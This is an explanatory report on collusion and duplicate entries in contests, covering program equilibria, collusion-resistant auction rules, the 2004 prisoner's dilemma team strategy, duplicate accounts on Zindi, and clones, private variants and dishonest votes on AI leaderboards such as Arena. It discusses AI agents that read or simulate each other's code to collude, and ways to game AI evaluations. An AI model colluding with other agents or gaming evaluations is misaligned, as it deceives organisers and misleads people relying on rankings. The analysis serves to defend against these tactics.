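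The same reasoning applies to the first-price auction. Suppose two bidders value an item at 10 and the reserve price is 3. Each submits a program that bids 3 if the other file is identical and 10 if it isn't. The files are identical, so the bids tie at 3, a coin toss decides the winner, and each bidder gains 3.5 on average. A bidder who submits a different program faces a rival bid of 10 and can gain nothing. This collusion doesn't require repeated auctions, side payments or messages between the programs.

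Tennenholtz's construction is easily broken, because two programs no longer match if a single character differs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, therefore considers programs that run their opponent's program to see what it does. Such a program treats opponents that act alike the same way, even if their code differs. This approach seems closer to what AI models could do, because nobody can work out a large model's behaviour by reading its weights, but anyone with a copy can run it and observe what it does.

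When a contest publishes submitted code matters more than whether it does. ARC Prize requires competitors to publish their code before they learn their official private scores, but this creates no opening for such collusion in the current round if all entries are final by then. Its test is also poorly suited to this kind of collusion, because one program's answers to a puzzle don't affect how another's are scored. The danger is greater in auctions and games among agents, where the entries' actions affect one another. In those contests, the organiser should lock all entries before releasing any code and run each one where it can't read the others.

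Publishing the code afterwards still has a drawback if the contest repeats. Owners can inspect last round's code to see whether a partner kept a bargain, which makes it easier to target punishment in later rounds. They can also run a rival's old entry to predict that rival's next one. But outsiders can search the same code for signs of collusion, and theory doesn't settle which effect is larger.

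### Rules built to resist rings

Group strategyproofness, a common standard for resistance to collusion, does not rule out bribes. It requires only that whenever a group's lie benefits one member, it hurts another. *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents* (Goldberg and Hartline, 2004) gives an example with 100 people and a service that costs $100 to provide. The rule finds the largest group whose members will each pay an equal share of the cost. One person values the service at $100, 98 people value it at $1 and the last values it at 99 cents. If everyone is honest, the first person pays $100 alone. If the last person instead bids $1, everyone gets the service for $1. The rule is group strategyproof, but this lie gains the first person $99 and loses the liar only one cent, so a small bribe is enough to arrange it.

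Goldberg and Hartline therefore looked for rules under which no group can raise its members' combined gain by lying, even if the members can pay one another. They proved that the only such rules are posted prices, where the organiser makes each bidder a take-it-or-leave-it offer that doesn't depend on anybody's bid. The result holds even if the rule only has to prevent this for pairs of bidders.

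Their proof compares what a lie costs one bidder with what it can earn a partner. Suppose a bidder raises a bid from v to b, and this increases their chance of winning by Δ. Cut the change into k equal steps. A bidder whose true value lies at the start of a step loses at most the size of the step times the change in their chance of winning over it. If no pair can profit from lying, the partner's gain over that step can't be larger. Adding the steps gives

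partner's gain ≤ (b − v) · Δ / k

Because k can be arbitrarily large, the partner can't gain at all. The same holds for the reverse change, so one bidder's bid can't affect the partner's outcome.

Posted prices cost the organiser a lot of revenue when it doesn't know what bidders will pay. Goldberg and Hartline showed that if bidders' values can range from $1 to $1,000, any posted-price rule may earn only about a seventh of what the best single price would bring. Bidding under extra names doesn't help a bidder when the organiser can serve everyone who accepts, as with access to a hosted model. With only one item, the organiser has to choose who gets the offer, and drawing lots would again give bidders a reason to add names.

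The same idea could be used for rewards by paying a fixed bounty to every entry that passes a set score. This would withstand rings, but it would also encourage submitters to enter clones of their own models. Hagen (2023), in *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement*, found that a buyer must offer a fixed price per unit if the sellers can trade both money and goods among themselves. But Hagen's sellers must pay to produce each additional unit, whereas a second copy of a model costs its owner almost nothing.

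Goldberg and Hartline also offer a compromise for large markets. The organiser counts the bidders willing to pay each price and rounds each count down to a point on a randomly placed grid, for instance one on which each point is double the last. The organiser then picks the price that looks most profitable. A small ring usually cannot change a rounded count. On this grid, if 1,000 bidders would pay a given price, a ring of five could change the rounded count in about 1.4% of draws. With 20 such bidders, the figure is 74%. The guarantee depends on the number of colluding bids, so it also weakens if one owner holds many accounts. If one owner controls 200 of the 1,000 bids, the figure rises to about 58%. A market with thousands of verified buyers could use this method, but its conditions would be hard to meet in most AI contests.

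An organiser can also exploit the information that colluders lack about one another. Laffont and Martimort (1997), in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, studied rings whose members hide what they know from each other. Such a ring must pay its members to be honest, much as the organiser does, and a well-designed contract can make that cost as large as the gain from colluding. In their model, collusion cost the organiser nothing as long as one member's private information revealed nothing about another's. Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, found that preventing collusion is costly when the members' information is correlated.

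Those models had two agents, each with only two possible types. *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) extended the approach to many more cases, including most cases of correlated information with three or more agents. Its introductory example has a buyer and two suppliers whose costs are equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. In a second-price auction the buyer pays $66.67 on average, but if the suppliers collude, the price rises to $100. The buyer can instead pay a fixed $66.67 to the higher bidder, who must then pay the lower bidder to do the job. If the suppliers' costs are $30 and $60, their equilibrium bids are $60 and $70. The cheaper supplier receives $60 and makes a $30 profit, and the other keeps the remaining $6.67.

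Under this arrangement, the suppliers can't get more money from the buyer by colluding, because the buyer's payment never changes. They can raise their joint profit only by giving the job to the cheaper supplier, and the bidding already does that.

An open competition would fail most of the conditions that Che and Kim set out. They assume that colluders sign up before they conspire. If the suppliers in the example can agree beforehand, they may refuse to take part whenever their costs exceed $66.67, and nothing in an open contest prevents that. The agents must also be willing and able to bear losses. With costs of $90 and $96, both suppliers would lose at least $10, and a small developer might not take that risk. The organiser has to know the distribution of costs, which it rarely will. If only some entrants may collude, the organiser also has to identify two members of the ring.

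Open competitions often meet only one of the conditions, that entrants know things about themselves that others don't. Even this may not hold when the entrants are AI agents, because two agents that can show each other their instructions, or run copies of each other, can prove what an item is worth to them. They would then avoid the difficulty of colluding with private information, which this whole approach relies on.

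Chen and Micali (2012) allow colluders much more power. In their model, bidders for a single good can form any number of coalitions, exchange money and coordinate perfectly, and the mechanism still guarantees an efficient outcome. This is encouraging for an organiser who mainly wants the good to go to the bidder who values it most, but the mechanism doesn't guarantee the seller a good price.

None of these results directly covers Buterin's jury-checked market, but that market's reward rule depends heavily on how entries relate to one another. In the earlier example, the jury's answer to a question is 0. Owners A and P would both honestly enter +1, because they use the same public model, and a rival enters −1. The best blend gives each side half the weight, so if the organiser splits ties evenly, A and P earn a quarter of the reward each and the rival earns half. If P agrees to enter −1 instead,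 using another public model known to err in that direction, P still earns a quarter, but A's share rises to half and the rival's falls to a quarter.

With $100,000 at stake, the switch is worth $25,000 to A and costs P nothing, so a small payment is enough to get P's help. P also gains nothing by secretly going back to +1, because that would still earn P a quarter. The partnership is therefore about as stable as a bidding ring in a second-price auction, and neither sealed submissions nor identity checks reliably prevent it.

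## Contests in which submitters colluded or entered twice

Contest records are the only way to find out whether people try to collude, since theorems can show only that collusion would benefit them. These records are incomplete because they cover only the teams that announced themselves and the cheats who were caught. The best-documented case is a 2004 tournament between simple programs. Its rules allowed owners to enter teams of programs, and the winners later published their method.

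### The 2004 prisoner's dilemma tournament

The tournament used the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players meet for many rounds, here about 200, so each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets 0.

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, ran two tournaments of this game in the early 1980s. Tit-for-tat, a program that cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, won both. To mark the twentieth anniversary, Graham Kendall, Paul Darwen and Xin Yao organised new tournaments in 2004 and 2005. Every program again played every other and the highest total won, but researchers could now enter several programs each. The organisers also added a league with noise, which sometimes reversed a program's chosen move.

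A group at the University of Southampton used the new rule to enter four teams of 28 programs, 112 in all (not the 60 sometimes reported), as Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) describe in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma tournament*. Slany and Kienreich, who entered a rival team, report in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* that the field had 223 entries, so Southampton supplied just over half of it.

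The programs could communicate only through their moves, so each Southampton program opened every game with a fixed series of moves and checked whether its opponent's opening matched a known series. Ordinary team members cooperated with one another and defected against outsiders. When they met their team's chosen leader, they kept cooperating while the leader defected. The leader played a normal strategy, such as tit-for-tat, against everyone outside the team.

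Over 200 rounds, a helper of this kind gives its leader close to 1,000 points, compared with 600 when both sides cooperate. A rival who meets the same helper gets only about 200, because both end up defecting. Each helper therefore puts the leader about 800 points further ahead of that rival than an ordinary cooperative opponent would.

Southampton took the top three places in the standard league, which had no noise, with 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511 points. The best program from outside Southampton was GRIM, a standard strategy that cooperates until its opponent first defects and then always defects. It scored 100,611, seven points more than OmegaTitForTat, a forgiving version of tit-for-tat that Slany and Kienreich had entered on its own. Southampton also won the noisy league, where its best leader scored 13% more than the nearest competing program. Lewis (2004) announced the victory for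 the university in *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* and openly described the winning programs as colluding.

The collusion may also have affected the ranking of the honest entries. Slany and Kienreich suggest that GRIM did well because so many programs defected against every outsider. GRIM always defected against them after their first defection, while OmegaTitForTat lost points by trying to restore cooperation. But in their simulations, OmegaTitForTat beat GRIM even when half the opponents always defected. GRIM had also played 0.92% more games than OmegaTitForTat, which is easily enough to explain the seven-point gap between them.

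### Why noise helped the team

Noise badly damages programs that depend on reciprocity. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other retaliates, and the retaliation provokes more defections. Southampton's programs avoided this problem among themselves because once they had recognised a teammate, they could ignore the occasional wrong move.

Noise could also garble the opening series, so that teammates failed to recognise each other. Rogers and colleagues treated this as the problem of sending a message over a noisy line and used an error-correcting code, a longer series that remains recognisable when a few of its moves are wrong. The longer signal loses the team points at the start of each game but makes recognition errors less common. In simulations with a team of five, the leader scored 14% more than an ordinary tit-for-tat player when the team used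 a short, uncoded signal, and 22% more when it used a 15-move error-correcting one.

They then measured how often a team member won against 18 standard programs, with one leader in each team and the better code:

| Team size | No noise | 10% of moves go wrong | 20% of moves go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 48% | 36% |
| 3 | 36% | 86% | 69% |
| 4 | 83% | 92% | 87% |
| 5 | 90% | 96% | 93% |

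A team of three programs made up a seventh of the field but won 86% of tournaments at the noise level the researchers had designed for. Its leader played tit-for-tat against outsiders, a strategy that several of the other programs outscored when no team was present. Southampton, whose entries made up half the field, therefore entered far more programs than it needed to win, at least against opponents who had no teams of their own.

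Slany and Kienreich worked out how many helpers it takes to make up for a leader's weaker play. Suppose the leader averages B points a round against outsiders and the best honest program averages A. A helper gives the leader 5 points a round and the honest program 1. With m helpers in a field of n, the leader comes out ahead when

m/n > (A − B) / (4 + A − B)

If the honest program averages 3 points and the leader 2.5, helpers have to make up just over 11% of the field, or 25 of 223 entries. The formula leaves out the points lost while the programs identify each other, but these matter little in a long game.

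### The 2005 cap and other repairs

For 2005 the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs, but teams still won. By then more researchers had seen what teams could do. A leader program entered by Slany and Kienreich won the standard league of 192 programs, and Rogers and colleagues report that representatives of different teams took three of the top four places. Southampton won the noisy league again, this time by 5%.

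Au (2006), in *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance*, tested how much the winner of the noisy league depended on its helpers. Three owners in that league had each entered one leader and 19 helpers. Since every game was separate, Au could exclude some helpers' games and recalculate everyone's average. With nine helpers removed from each team, Au's own best program overtook Southampton's leader, which still had ten helpers. Au had an obvious interest in this result, but the calculation used the organisers' data and is simple enough for anyone to repeat.

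Au had also entered 20 programs. When Au removed most of these from the calculation, most other programs' averages fell, because Au's programs had been cooperating with them, whereas removing the helpers made the other programs' averages rise. A limit on the number of entries treats both owners alike, although only the helpers were there to hurt competitors. In any contest where entries play each other, an organiser could run the same check on every owner's entries before announcing a winner.

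Other researchers proposed eliminating weak programs between rounds, so that helpers that sacrifice points would drop out and leave their leader without support. This works moderately well without noise. But Rogers and colleagues found that in noisy games the helpers finished just behind their leader, because they gained more from cooperating with each other than they gave away. When the format repeatedly removed the program with the lowest running total, teams of three won every tournament instead of 86% of them.

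When the worst program was eliminated based only on the latest round, the team's success rate fell to 49%, mostly because chance had more influence on who survived. A team of five still won 55% of the time under this format, while the next most successful program won 20%.

Beaufils and Mathieu (2006), in *Cheating is not playing*, suggest giving every member of a coalition the coalition's average score. This would remove the reason to sacrifice one program for another, but the organiser first has to know who belongs to the coalition, which they admit is often difficult. Averaging also wouldn't have been enough in the noisy simulations, where every team with three or more members had a higher average score than the best outsider.

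### Hidden teams and false suspicion

Slany and Kienreich also tested how easily an owner could hide a team. They entered some programs openly and two more under the name of an invented student at a technical school in Timisoara, Romania. The covering email came from a free Romanian account and contained deliberate typing mistakes. As far as Slany and Kienreich could tell, the organisers didn't notice in 2004, or in 2005, when the leader of this hidden team came fifth in the standard league.

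Their open attempt to win by numbers did less well. In 2004 they submitted 11,110 numbered copies of one helper, and the organisers admitted only one. Slany and Kienreich calculate that even 100 more helpers would have raised their best score to about 196,000, well above the 137,000 they estimate for Southampton's leader in the larger field. They were puzzled that the organisers had cut their team but admitted 112 programs from Southampton, whose own account says there was no limit on entries that year. The size of the admitted teams probably affected the result more than how the programs played.

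It is also easy to suspect innocent entrants. One league in 2005 allowed only one program per team, and OmegaTitForTat came a close second. Slany and Kienreich noticed that some of the weakest programs had cooperated with the winner while it defected, after what looked like a prearranged opening. These programs did not do this against standard opponents, but they did against OmegaTitForTat, whose owners knew they had arranged nothing. Both leading programs try to restore cooperation when it breaks down, and those attempts had apparently triggered the weak programs' behaviour by accident. Slany and Kienreich concluded that the winning team had most likely not colluded.

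They also proved that no general method can decide whether two programs collude, even given their source code. A program could run any computation first and play its part in a collusive pattern only if that computation finishes. A method that could always tell whether such a program colludes could also tell whether the computation finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no method can do this for every computation.

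The proof matters less in practice than it may seem. It covers programs with no time limit, but an organiser can set one, play the two programs against each other for 200 rounds and look at what they did. It also uses a narrow definition of collusion, under which a program that always defects and one that always cooperates count as colluding even if their owners have never met. Slany and Kienreich accept that formal methods can't settle what counts as collusion. The organisers of the 2005 league could see every move but would still have had to guess whether the pattern was deliberate.

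### Did the team only exploit free entry?

Some readers thought the 2004 result showed more about the rules than about cooperation. *Iterated PD* (Bertram, 2004) reported the result on the blog Crooked Timber, where the economist John Quiggin commented that Southampton had won only because the tournament ranked individual programs. The average score of its programs was apparently low. Another commenter, dsquared, compared the helpers to soldiers and religious martyrs and argued that life has plenty of contests in which some people sacrifice themselves so others can win.

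Patri Friedman replied that soldiers and martyrs take a lot of resources to produce, whereas Southampton's extra entries took none. He thought the team had found a design flaw, which was worth knowing about but was not evidence about human behaviour. He seems right about people. But in AI competitions, extra entries normally take almost no resources and the top rank brings most of the benefit, so his objection is a good reason to take the result seriously there.

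Beaufils and Mathieu object on scientific grounds. A tournament is supposed to compare many different strategies, which it can't do if one owner fills it with entries. They show that copies can distort a ranking even when they don't recognise each other. For example, tit-for-tat plays ten-round games against a program that always defects and one that alternates between cooperating and defecting. Tit-for-tat comes last with 32 points, behind the defecting program with 44 and the alternating one with 33. When they add a second copy of tit-for-tat, both copies score 62 and share first place, while the program that always defects drops from first to last. The copies gain because tit-for-tat does well against itself.

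Slany and Kienreich recommend that public contests accept only one strategy from each participant, but they concede that this wouldn't stop different participants from agreeing on a coalition beforehand. The rule would have blocked Southampton's teams, but not the invented student or a lecturer who persuaded students to take part. Slany and Kienreich point out that one of them taught 750 computer science students a year.

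Southampton's method suits auctions and games among agents, as does collusion between programs that read one another. In a contest scored against an answer key, a helper entry can't give points to its leader, so the owner needs some other reason to enter twice.

### Duplicate accounts in prize contests

Recent disputes on Zindi, a platform for data science contests, suggest that people use multiple accounts mainly to get more tries. In *Cheating*, a forum thread from January 2026, a participant accused one person of running five accounts with matching results and more than 200 submissions between them. The prize was $1,500. A Zindi representative promised to investigate but announced no finding in the thread.

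A clearer case came up in May 2026, five days before the end of a $10,000 contest on predicting solar radiation. In the thread *How to catch a cheater?* (2026), a participant reported eight accounts, all created that day, with very similar and very good scores. Each had used all ten of its allowed submissions, so a single owner would have made 80 attempts in a day. A Zindi representative later confirmed that the platform had reviewed the accounts users listed, removed them and several others from the leaderboard, and put them on probation.

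At least one accusation in the thread was wrong. A participant named in a list of suspects pointed out that their account was older and their last submission was five days old, and the accuser apologised. Another participant complained that Zindi had removed only the secondary accounts and missed the main ones behind them. Nobody outside Zindi can check this, because the platform doesn't discuss individual cases in public.

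The day after the first report, Zindi announced in *Community Update* (meganomaly, 2026) that it had acted against "a number of users" after a week of investigations into several contests. The violations included coordinated activity and sharing submissions. A user loses 2,000 ranking points and six months' eligibility for prizes for a first offence, and is permanently banned for a second. The announcement confirms that duplicate or coordinated entries occurred. It doesn't show how common they were, since Zindi gave no numbers and some owners may have escaped notice.

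The evidence from DrivenData, a similar platform, is weaker. In the undated thread *Suspicious submissions*, participants reported several new accounts that had each made three submissions within a few hours and received almost identical scores. Another participant replied that good scores don't always take many submissions. Someone who appears to be an official promised to check the top solutions and disqualify any cheats, but didn't confirm that the accounts had the same owner.

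### What the extra accounts are for

Participants in the solar contest thought the duplicate accounts were probing the public leaderboard. Each published score reveals a little about the hidden answers, so an owner with eight accounts can learn about eight times as much in a day. The owner can then use that information to tune a model entered from another account, and abandon the probing accounts. If Zindi catches only the abandoned accounts, the owner loses almost nothing.

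Zindi bases the final ranking on the part of the test data that the public scores don't cover. This limits the value of probing but may not remove it. If the two parts are alike, a blend of models tuned to the public part will often do better on the other part too, much as it would with some extra training data.

Each extra account may also give its owner another final entry, and so another chance to score well by luck. A holdout doesn't help against this, because the owner doesn't need to know anything about the hidden answers.

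Zindi's rules also give the top ten 48 hours to hand over their code on request, and it verifies the code of the top three in contests with prizes. In a €35,000 contest on diagnosing faults in telecom networks, which closed in February 2026, teams had to submit their model as well as their code to be eligible for the final evaluation, which also tested whether the solutions were reproducible and would generalise (meganomaly, 2026, *Evaluation Complete*).

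This kind of check should catch people who can't explain where their answers came from, but it is much less likely to catch an owner whose second account runs a real model of its own. Working code also doesn't show how its author chose the settings. The participant who reported the eight accounts in May worried that probing might fool organisers even when they had the code.

The participants disagreed about what Zindi should do instead. One wanted identity checks before anyone could join, as on Kaggle, a larger contest platform owned by Google. Another answered that checking documents is expensive, creates legal duties in many countries and would drive some entrants away. A third said that outside firms now sell such checks, and that Kaggle uses one of them. The cheapest suggestion was to stop accepting new entrants a week or two before the deadline.

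The solar contest accepted new entrants until its last day. A later Zindi contest, on finding fish ponds in satellite images, closed enrolment nine days before the end, according to the contest details shown above Koleshjr's (2026) complaint, *This level of silence is not acceptable*. An early deadline stops owners from opening extra accounts in the final days, though Zindi may have had other reasons for the change. An owner who plans ahead can still open accounts in the first week and leave them idle. Koleshjr's complaint was about a different problem, leaked information that let people score very well without building a useful model. Exploiting such a leak doesn't require extra accounts.

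Extra entries help most when the scoring is noisy, so they are a particular concern in jury-checked markets such as Deep Funding. If jurors disagree as often as they did in its first pilot, even a good entry might match a juror's choice on only about 60% of comparisons. Suppose such a contest scores entries on 100 comparisons and pays only the best one. Luck will typically move an entry's score about five percentage points up or down. An owner with one such entry can expect it to score 60%, while an owner with eight equally good entries that err independently can expect the best to score about 67%.

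With 1,000 comparisons, the same eight entries would gain only about two points from luck. Buterin's rule also reduces the problem because it doesn't pay only the closest entry. However, an entry that happens to match the jury's sample still gets more weight than it deserves. More jury answers would help with this too, but would take some of the human time the market is meant to save.

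## Audits and simulations of rankings built from votes

Luck affects voting arenas too, because they score each model on a limited number of votes from visitors who often disagree. Arenas publish much of their data, so outsiders can measure how much luck, extra entries and dishonest votes change a ranking. Most of this work concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena.

### From votes to scores

Under the Bradley-Terry formula that Arena uses, a model A with strength R_A beats a model B with strength R_B with probability

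P(A beats B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

The platform chooses the strengths that make the votes it has collected most probable. If v(A,B) is the number of votes that prefer A to B, it maximises

Σ v(A,B) · ln P(A beats B)

where the sum covers every pair in both orders. Only the gaps between strengths matter, so the platform can stretch and shift them. Arena shows them on the scale that chess ratings use, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one and a lead of 17 points means winning about 52.4% of the votes.

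Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard. Luck typically moves a score about 11 points up or down after 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, and about 6 points after 3,000. These errors are large compared with the gaps between good models. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model in first place beat the one in 20th place only 58% of the time. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of 56 points, so neighbouring models were about three points apart on average.

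### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Companies can test several unreleased models on the arena under anonymous names, then publish the best score and withdraw the other models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using about two million comparisons covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find the anonymous models, they also collected 5,800 comparisons from the live site between January and March 2025. They found ten variants from Google and 27 from Meta, all of Meta's shortly before it released Llama 4. Meta had 16 more on the arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images.

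The audit's lead authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena, and they disclose that this experience prompted the study. To test how much a second entry can help, they submitted two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that the copies were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them.

Arena replied that the two scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, since with the intervals the audit reports, two identical copies would end up at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. But the reply doesn't address the audit's point that an owner can keep the luckier copy. When Hays and colleagues wrote, Arena gave each model its own rank, without ties, so the luckier copy would have ranked higher.

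The two sides disagree much more about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated a company that tests many variants and publishes the best. They report a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants in the text of their paper, but about 100 points for ten in a summary box. Arena replied that these numbers depend on how much the simulated variants differ, and that the auditors had chosen this amount arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

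Luck alone could plausibly produce Arena's figure. If 50 identical variants each had 3,000 votes, the best score would typically be about 14 points too high. Where neighbouring models are three points apart, even 11 points can move a model up three or four places. After 1,000 votes, luck produces score differences much too small to explain a 50-point gain from 20 variants, so most of that gain would have to come from some variants being better than others.

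Arena says a benchmark is meant to help a company find its best model. That is reasonable if the public then gets the same model, and if the qualities that win votes also make a model useful. Meta's Llama 4 gave reason to doubt that these conditions hold. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version it entered was customised to please human voters. Arena then also added the publicly downloadable version.

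Submitting extra variants also brings in more data. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of the arena's prompts they received rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They then tested a model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions in the arena's style. Raising arena data from 0% to 70% of its training data lifted its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that an AI judge scores this test, so the result doesn't show that human voters would have preferred the model.

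Arena has only partly changed its policy since the audit. In September 2025, it began adding a "preliminary" tag to any model whose maker had first tested it anonymously, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The tag stays until the model receives enough new votes after release. By April 2026, a company that wanted a score before releasing a model publicly also had to confirm in writing that it would release the same model, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

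Singh and colleagues mainly asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently, and they also suggested a limit of about three variants at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Under its current policy, companies can still test multiple variants, subject to capacity, and Arena shares the results with them privately. New votes gradually reduce the advantage from a lucky start. If the earlier votes remain in the calculation, a bonus of 11 points after 3,000 votes falls to about 7 after another 2,000.

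### Clones as extra draws

Hays and colleagues studied what happens when an owner enters clones openly and leaves them all on the leaderboard. Each clone collects its own votes, so its score has its own random error. The owner cares mainly about its highest-placed model, so each clone is another chance to score well by luck. The researchers call this the lottery-ticket effect.

Suppose that n owners have equally good models and one of them enters k copies while the others enter one each. Every entry is equally likely to come first, so this owner wins with probability

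k / (k + n − 1)

If all models are equally good, an owner facing nine rival models comes first 10% of the time with one entry, 18% with two and 53% with ten. Real models differ in quality, and a clone also changes the field that the other models face, which can help or hurt its owner. Hays and colleagues proved that the benefit of an extra chance to win is larger than this second effect when the arena has enough models and votes, provided that the model has a real chance of coming first on some list and its owner isn't already certain to win there. That list can be a narrow one, such as the ranking of models with downloadable weights.

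A simulation based on Arena's leaderboards as of 1 January 2026 treated each published score as the model's true strength. It added one to five clones of one model at a time, drew new votes from the Bradley-Terry formula and recorded the clones' best rank. Some models rose seven or more places with a single clone.

The gains from cloning were largest on the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and longer conversations, where each pair of models averaged fewer than 30 votes. They were much smaller on the main text leaderboard. Models near the top and bottom also gained little, partly because scores there are further apart. Cloning therefore looks most useful to a mid-ranked model in a specialist category, where buyers may still consult the rankings.

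The simulated voters behaved exactly as the formula assumes, so the gains don't come from a poor fit between the formula and the votes. Treating published scores as true strengths probably makes the estimates too low, if anything, because luck has spread those scores further apart than the models' real strengths.

### You-Rank-We-Rank

Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank, which requires no test for whether two models are copies. It has four steps:

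1. Each producer submits its models together with a list that ranks them from best to worst.
2. The platform collects votes and calculates Bradley-Terry scores as usual.
3. The platform goes down each producer's list and lowers any model's score that is higher than the score of a model listed above it. Each model ends up with the lowest score among itself and all those above it on the list.
4. The platform ranks all models by these corrected scores and uses the producer's own order to break ties between its models.

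Suppose a producer enters two identical copies whose true score is 1,400, and by chance one scores 1,410 and the other 1,390. The producer had to list one of them first without knowing which would score higher.

| Copy listed first | Copy listed second | Producer's best score today | Best score under You-Rank-We-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,410 | 1,390 | 1,410 | 1,410 |
| 1,390 | 1,410 | 1,410 | 1,390 |

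Today the producer gets 1,410 either way. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, it averages 1,400, the same as with a single entry, because its best score is always that of the copy it listed first.

A clone can still help slightly by changing the other models' scores, so the guarantee is approximate. With enough models and enough votes per pair, a producer that enters each of its distinct models once could gain only slightly by doing anything else. The possible gain shrinks with the square root of the number of votes per pair, so quadrupling the votes halves it. The guarantee holds whatever lists the producers submit. In the January 2026 simulation, the average gain from cloning fell to about zero, though a few models still rose by around two places.

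The lists can also make the ranking more accurate, since producers often know which of their models is better. If every list is correct, the largest error in any score can't increase. In the simulations, the ranking improved even when the lists contained mistakes, until there were very many.

Producers may have a reason to submit a false list. Suppose a company has a closed model and a slightly weaker open one, and its only chance of winning a leaderboard is with the open model on the leaderboard for open models. If the company truthfully lists the closed model first, an unlucky low score for that model will also lower the open model's score. Listing the open model first avoids this risk. The platform could apply the correction separately within each leaderboard, but then two models might appear in opposite orders on different leaderboards.

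An honest producer can also be wrong about its own models, and a wrong list can spoil the ranking no matter how many votes come in. Hays and colleagues therefore suggest enforcing the list only between models whose confidence intervals overlap.

The hardest problem is that models arrive over time. A producer could enter one clone, look at its score, list a new clone above it, and repeat this until one scores high by chance. Hays and colleagues leave this problem open, and it matters on a platform that adds models almost every day. Placing each new entry at the bottom of its producer's list would prevent this, but it would also hold every improved model down to its predecessor's score, at least until the votes clearly separated the two.

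### One owner behind two company names

You-Rank-We-Rank corrects scores only within each producer's list. In their simulation, Hays and colleagues identified each model's producer by the organisation name that Arena shows beside it. An owner who enters one copy of a model under each of two company names therefore submits two lists, and the copies' scores are not corrected against each other. Against nine equal rivals, the owner's chance of winning rises back to 18%, and with ten names it would again be 53%.

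The remedy therefore still depends on telling owners apart, the problem that Douceur's theorem addresses. It does make cheating harder, since setting up a believable AI company takes more work than submitting another version of a model. Arena's rules add to that work by requiring that a listed model be available to the public worldwide and that its API stay open for at least 30 days after launch. The current policy also accepts only "first-party foundation models", a restriction that the April 2026 version didn't contain.

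One model can openly appear on a leaderboard through two companies. In September 2025, Arena listed versions of the image model Seedream 4 hosted on the platform fal.ai separately from the version hosted by its maker, ByteDance. According to the changelog, Arena named them as distinct models because they were hosted differently. There is no sign that anyone meant to gain from this, but an organiser who identifies owners by the host's name could easily count one owner as two.

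An owner who wants publicity has less use for a secret second name, because a win under that name doesn't advertise the owner's main company. A second name is more useful when the reward is money, or when the second company's models can push a rival down the ranking. To prevent this, an organiser would need to check who owns each company or test whether two models have a common origin.

### Votes cast to move a ranking

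An owner can also influence the votes without changing the entries. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that a voter could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether a particular model had written an answer, even though the arena hides the models' names. They also used past votes to simulate an attacker who always supports one model. The attacker needed 696 votes to move the second-placed model to first, and 3,127 to move the fifth-placed model to first.

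The attacker would need far more conversations than votes, because Arena chooses which models appear. In the simulation, those two moves required about 45,000 and 206,000 prompts, which gives the platform many chances to notice the attack. Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast one user could vote and a system for detecting malicious users, and Huang and colleagues worked with its developers on adding logins and more bot checks. Arena said at the time that it knew of no real attempts. In September 2025 it began discarding votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns.

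Models are harder to keep anonymous when they generate images. In *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures*, Naseh, Suri and colleagues (2025) picked the right model out of 19 about 87% of the time, using only the image and the prompt.

The November 2026 study *Leaderboard Hacking* used a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. It limited the attacker to adding 10,000 votes in the voting and prompting attacks and ten copies of a model in the nomination attack.

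| Tactic | Largest rise | Suggested countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest votes | 20 places | bot checks, verified logins, and no viewing of many answers without voting |
| Prompts on topics or in languages that suit one model | 15 places | equal weight for each group of similar prompts |
| Copies of a model that hurts a rival | 15 places | less weight for wins by weak models |
| Copies and chosen prompts together | 45 places | both of the last two |

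Votes on other models can also help a target by lowering its rivals' scores. An attacker therefore doesn't have to wait for the target to appear, which weakens the protection that random pairing gives.

Adding a copy of a third model can change which of two models ranks first. Suppose each pair of models gets 100 votes. B beats A by 55 to 45, A beats C by 70 to 30, and B beats C by 62 to 38. When every pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry ranking is the same as a ranking by total wins, so B leads A by 117 to 115. If a copy of C enters and gets the same results as C against A and B, A gains 70 wins and B gains 62. A then leads by 185 to 179, although the votes between A and B have not changed.

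This can happen because A loses to B but does better than B against C, a pattern that giving each model a single strength score can't describe. Hays and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the formula fits, so it doesn't cover such cases. The 15-place figure may still be too high for a live arena, because the study copied C's existing votes along with C. This repeats any luck in those votes up to ten times, whereas real copies would collect new votes.

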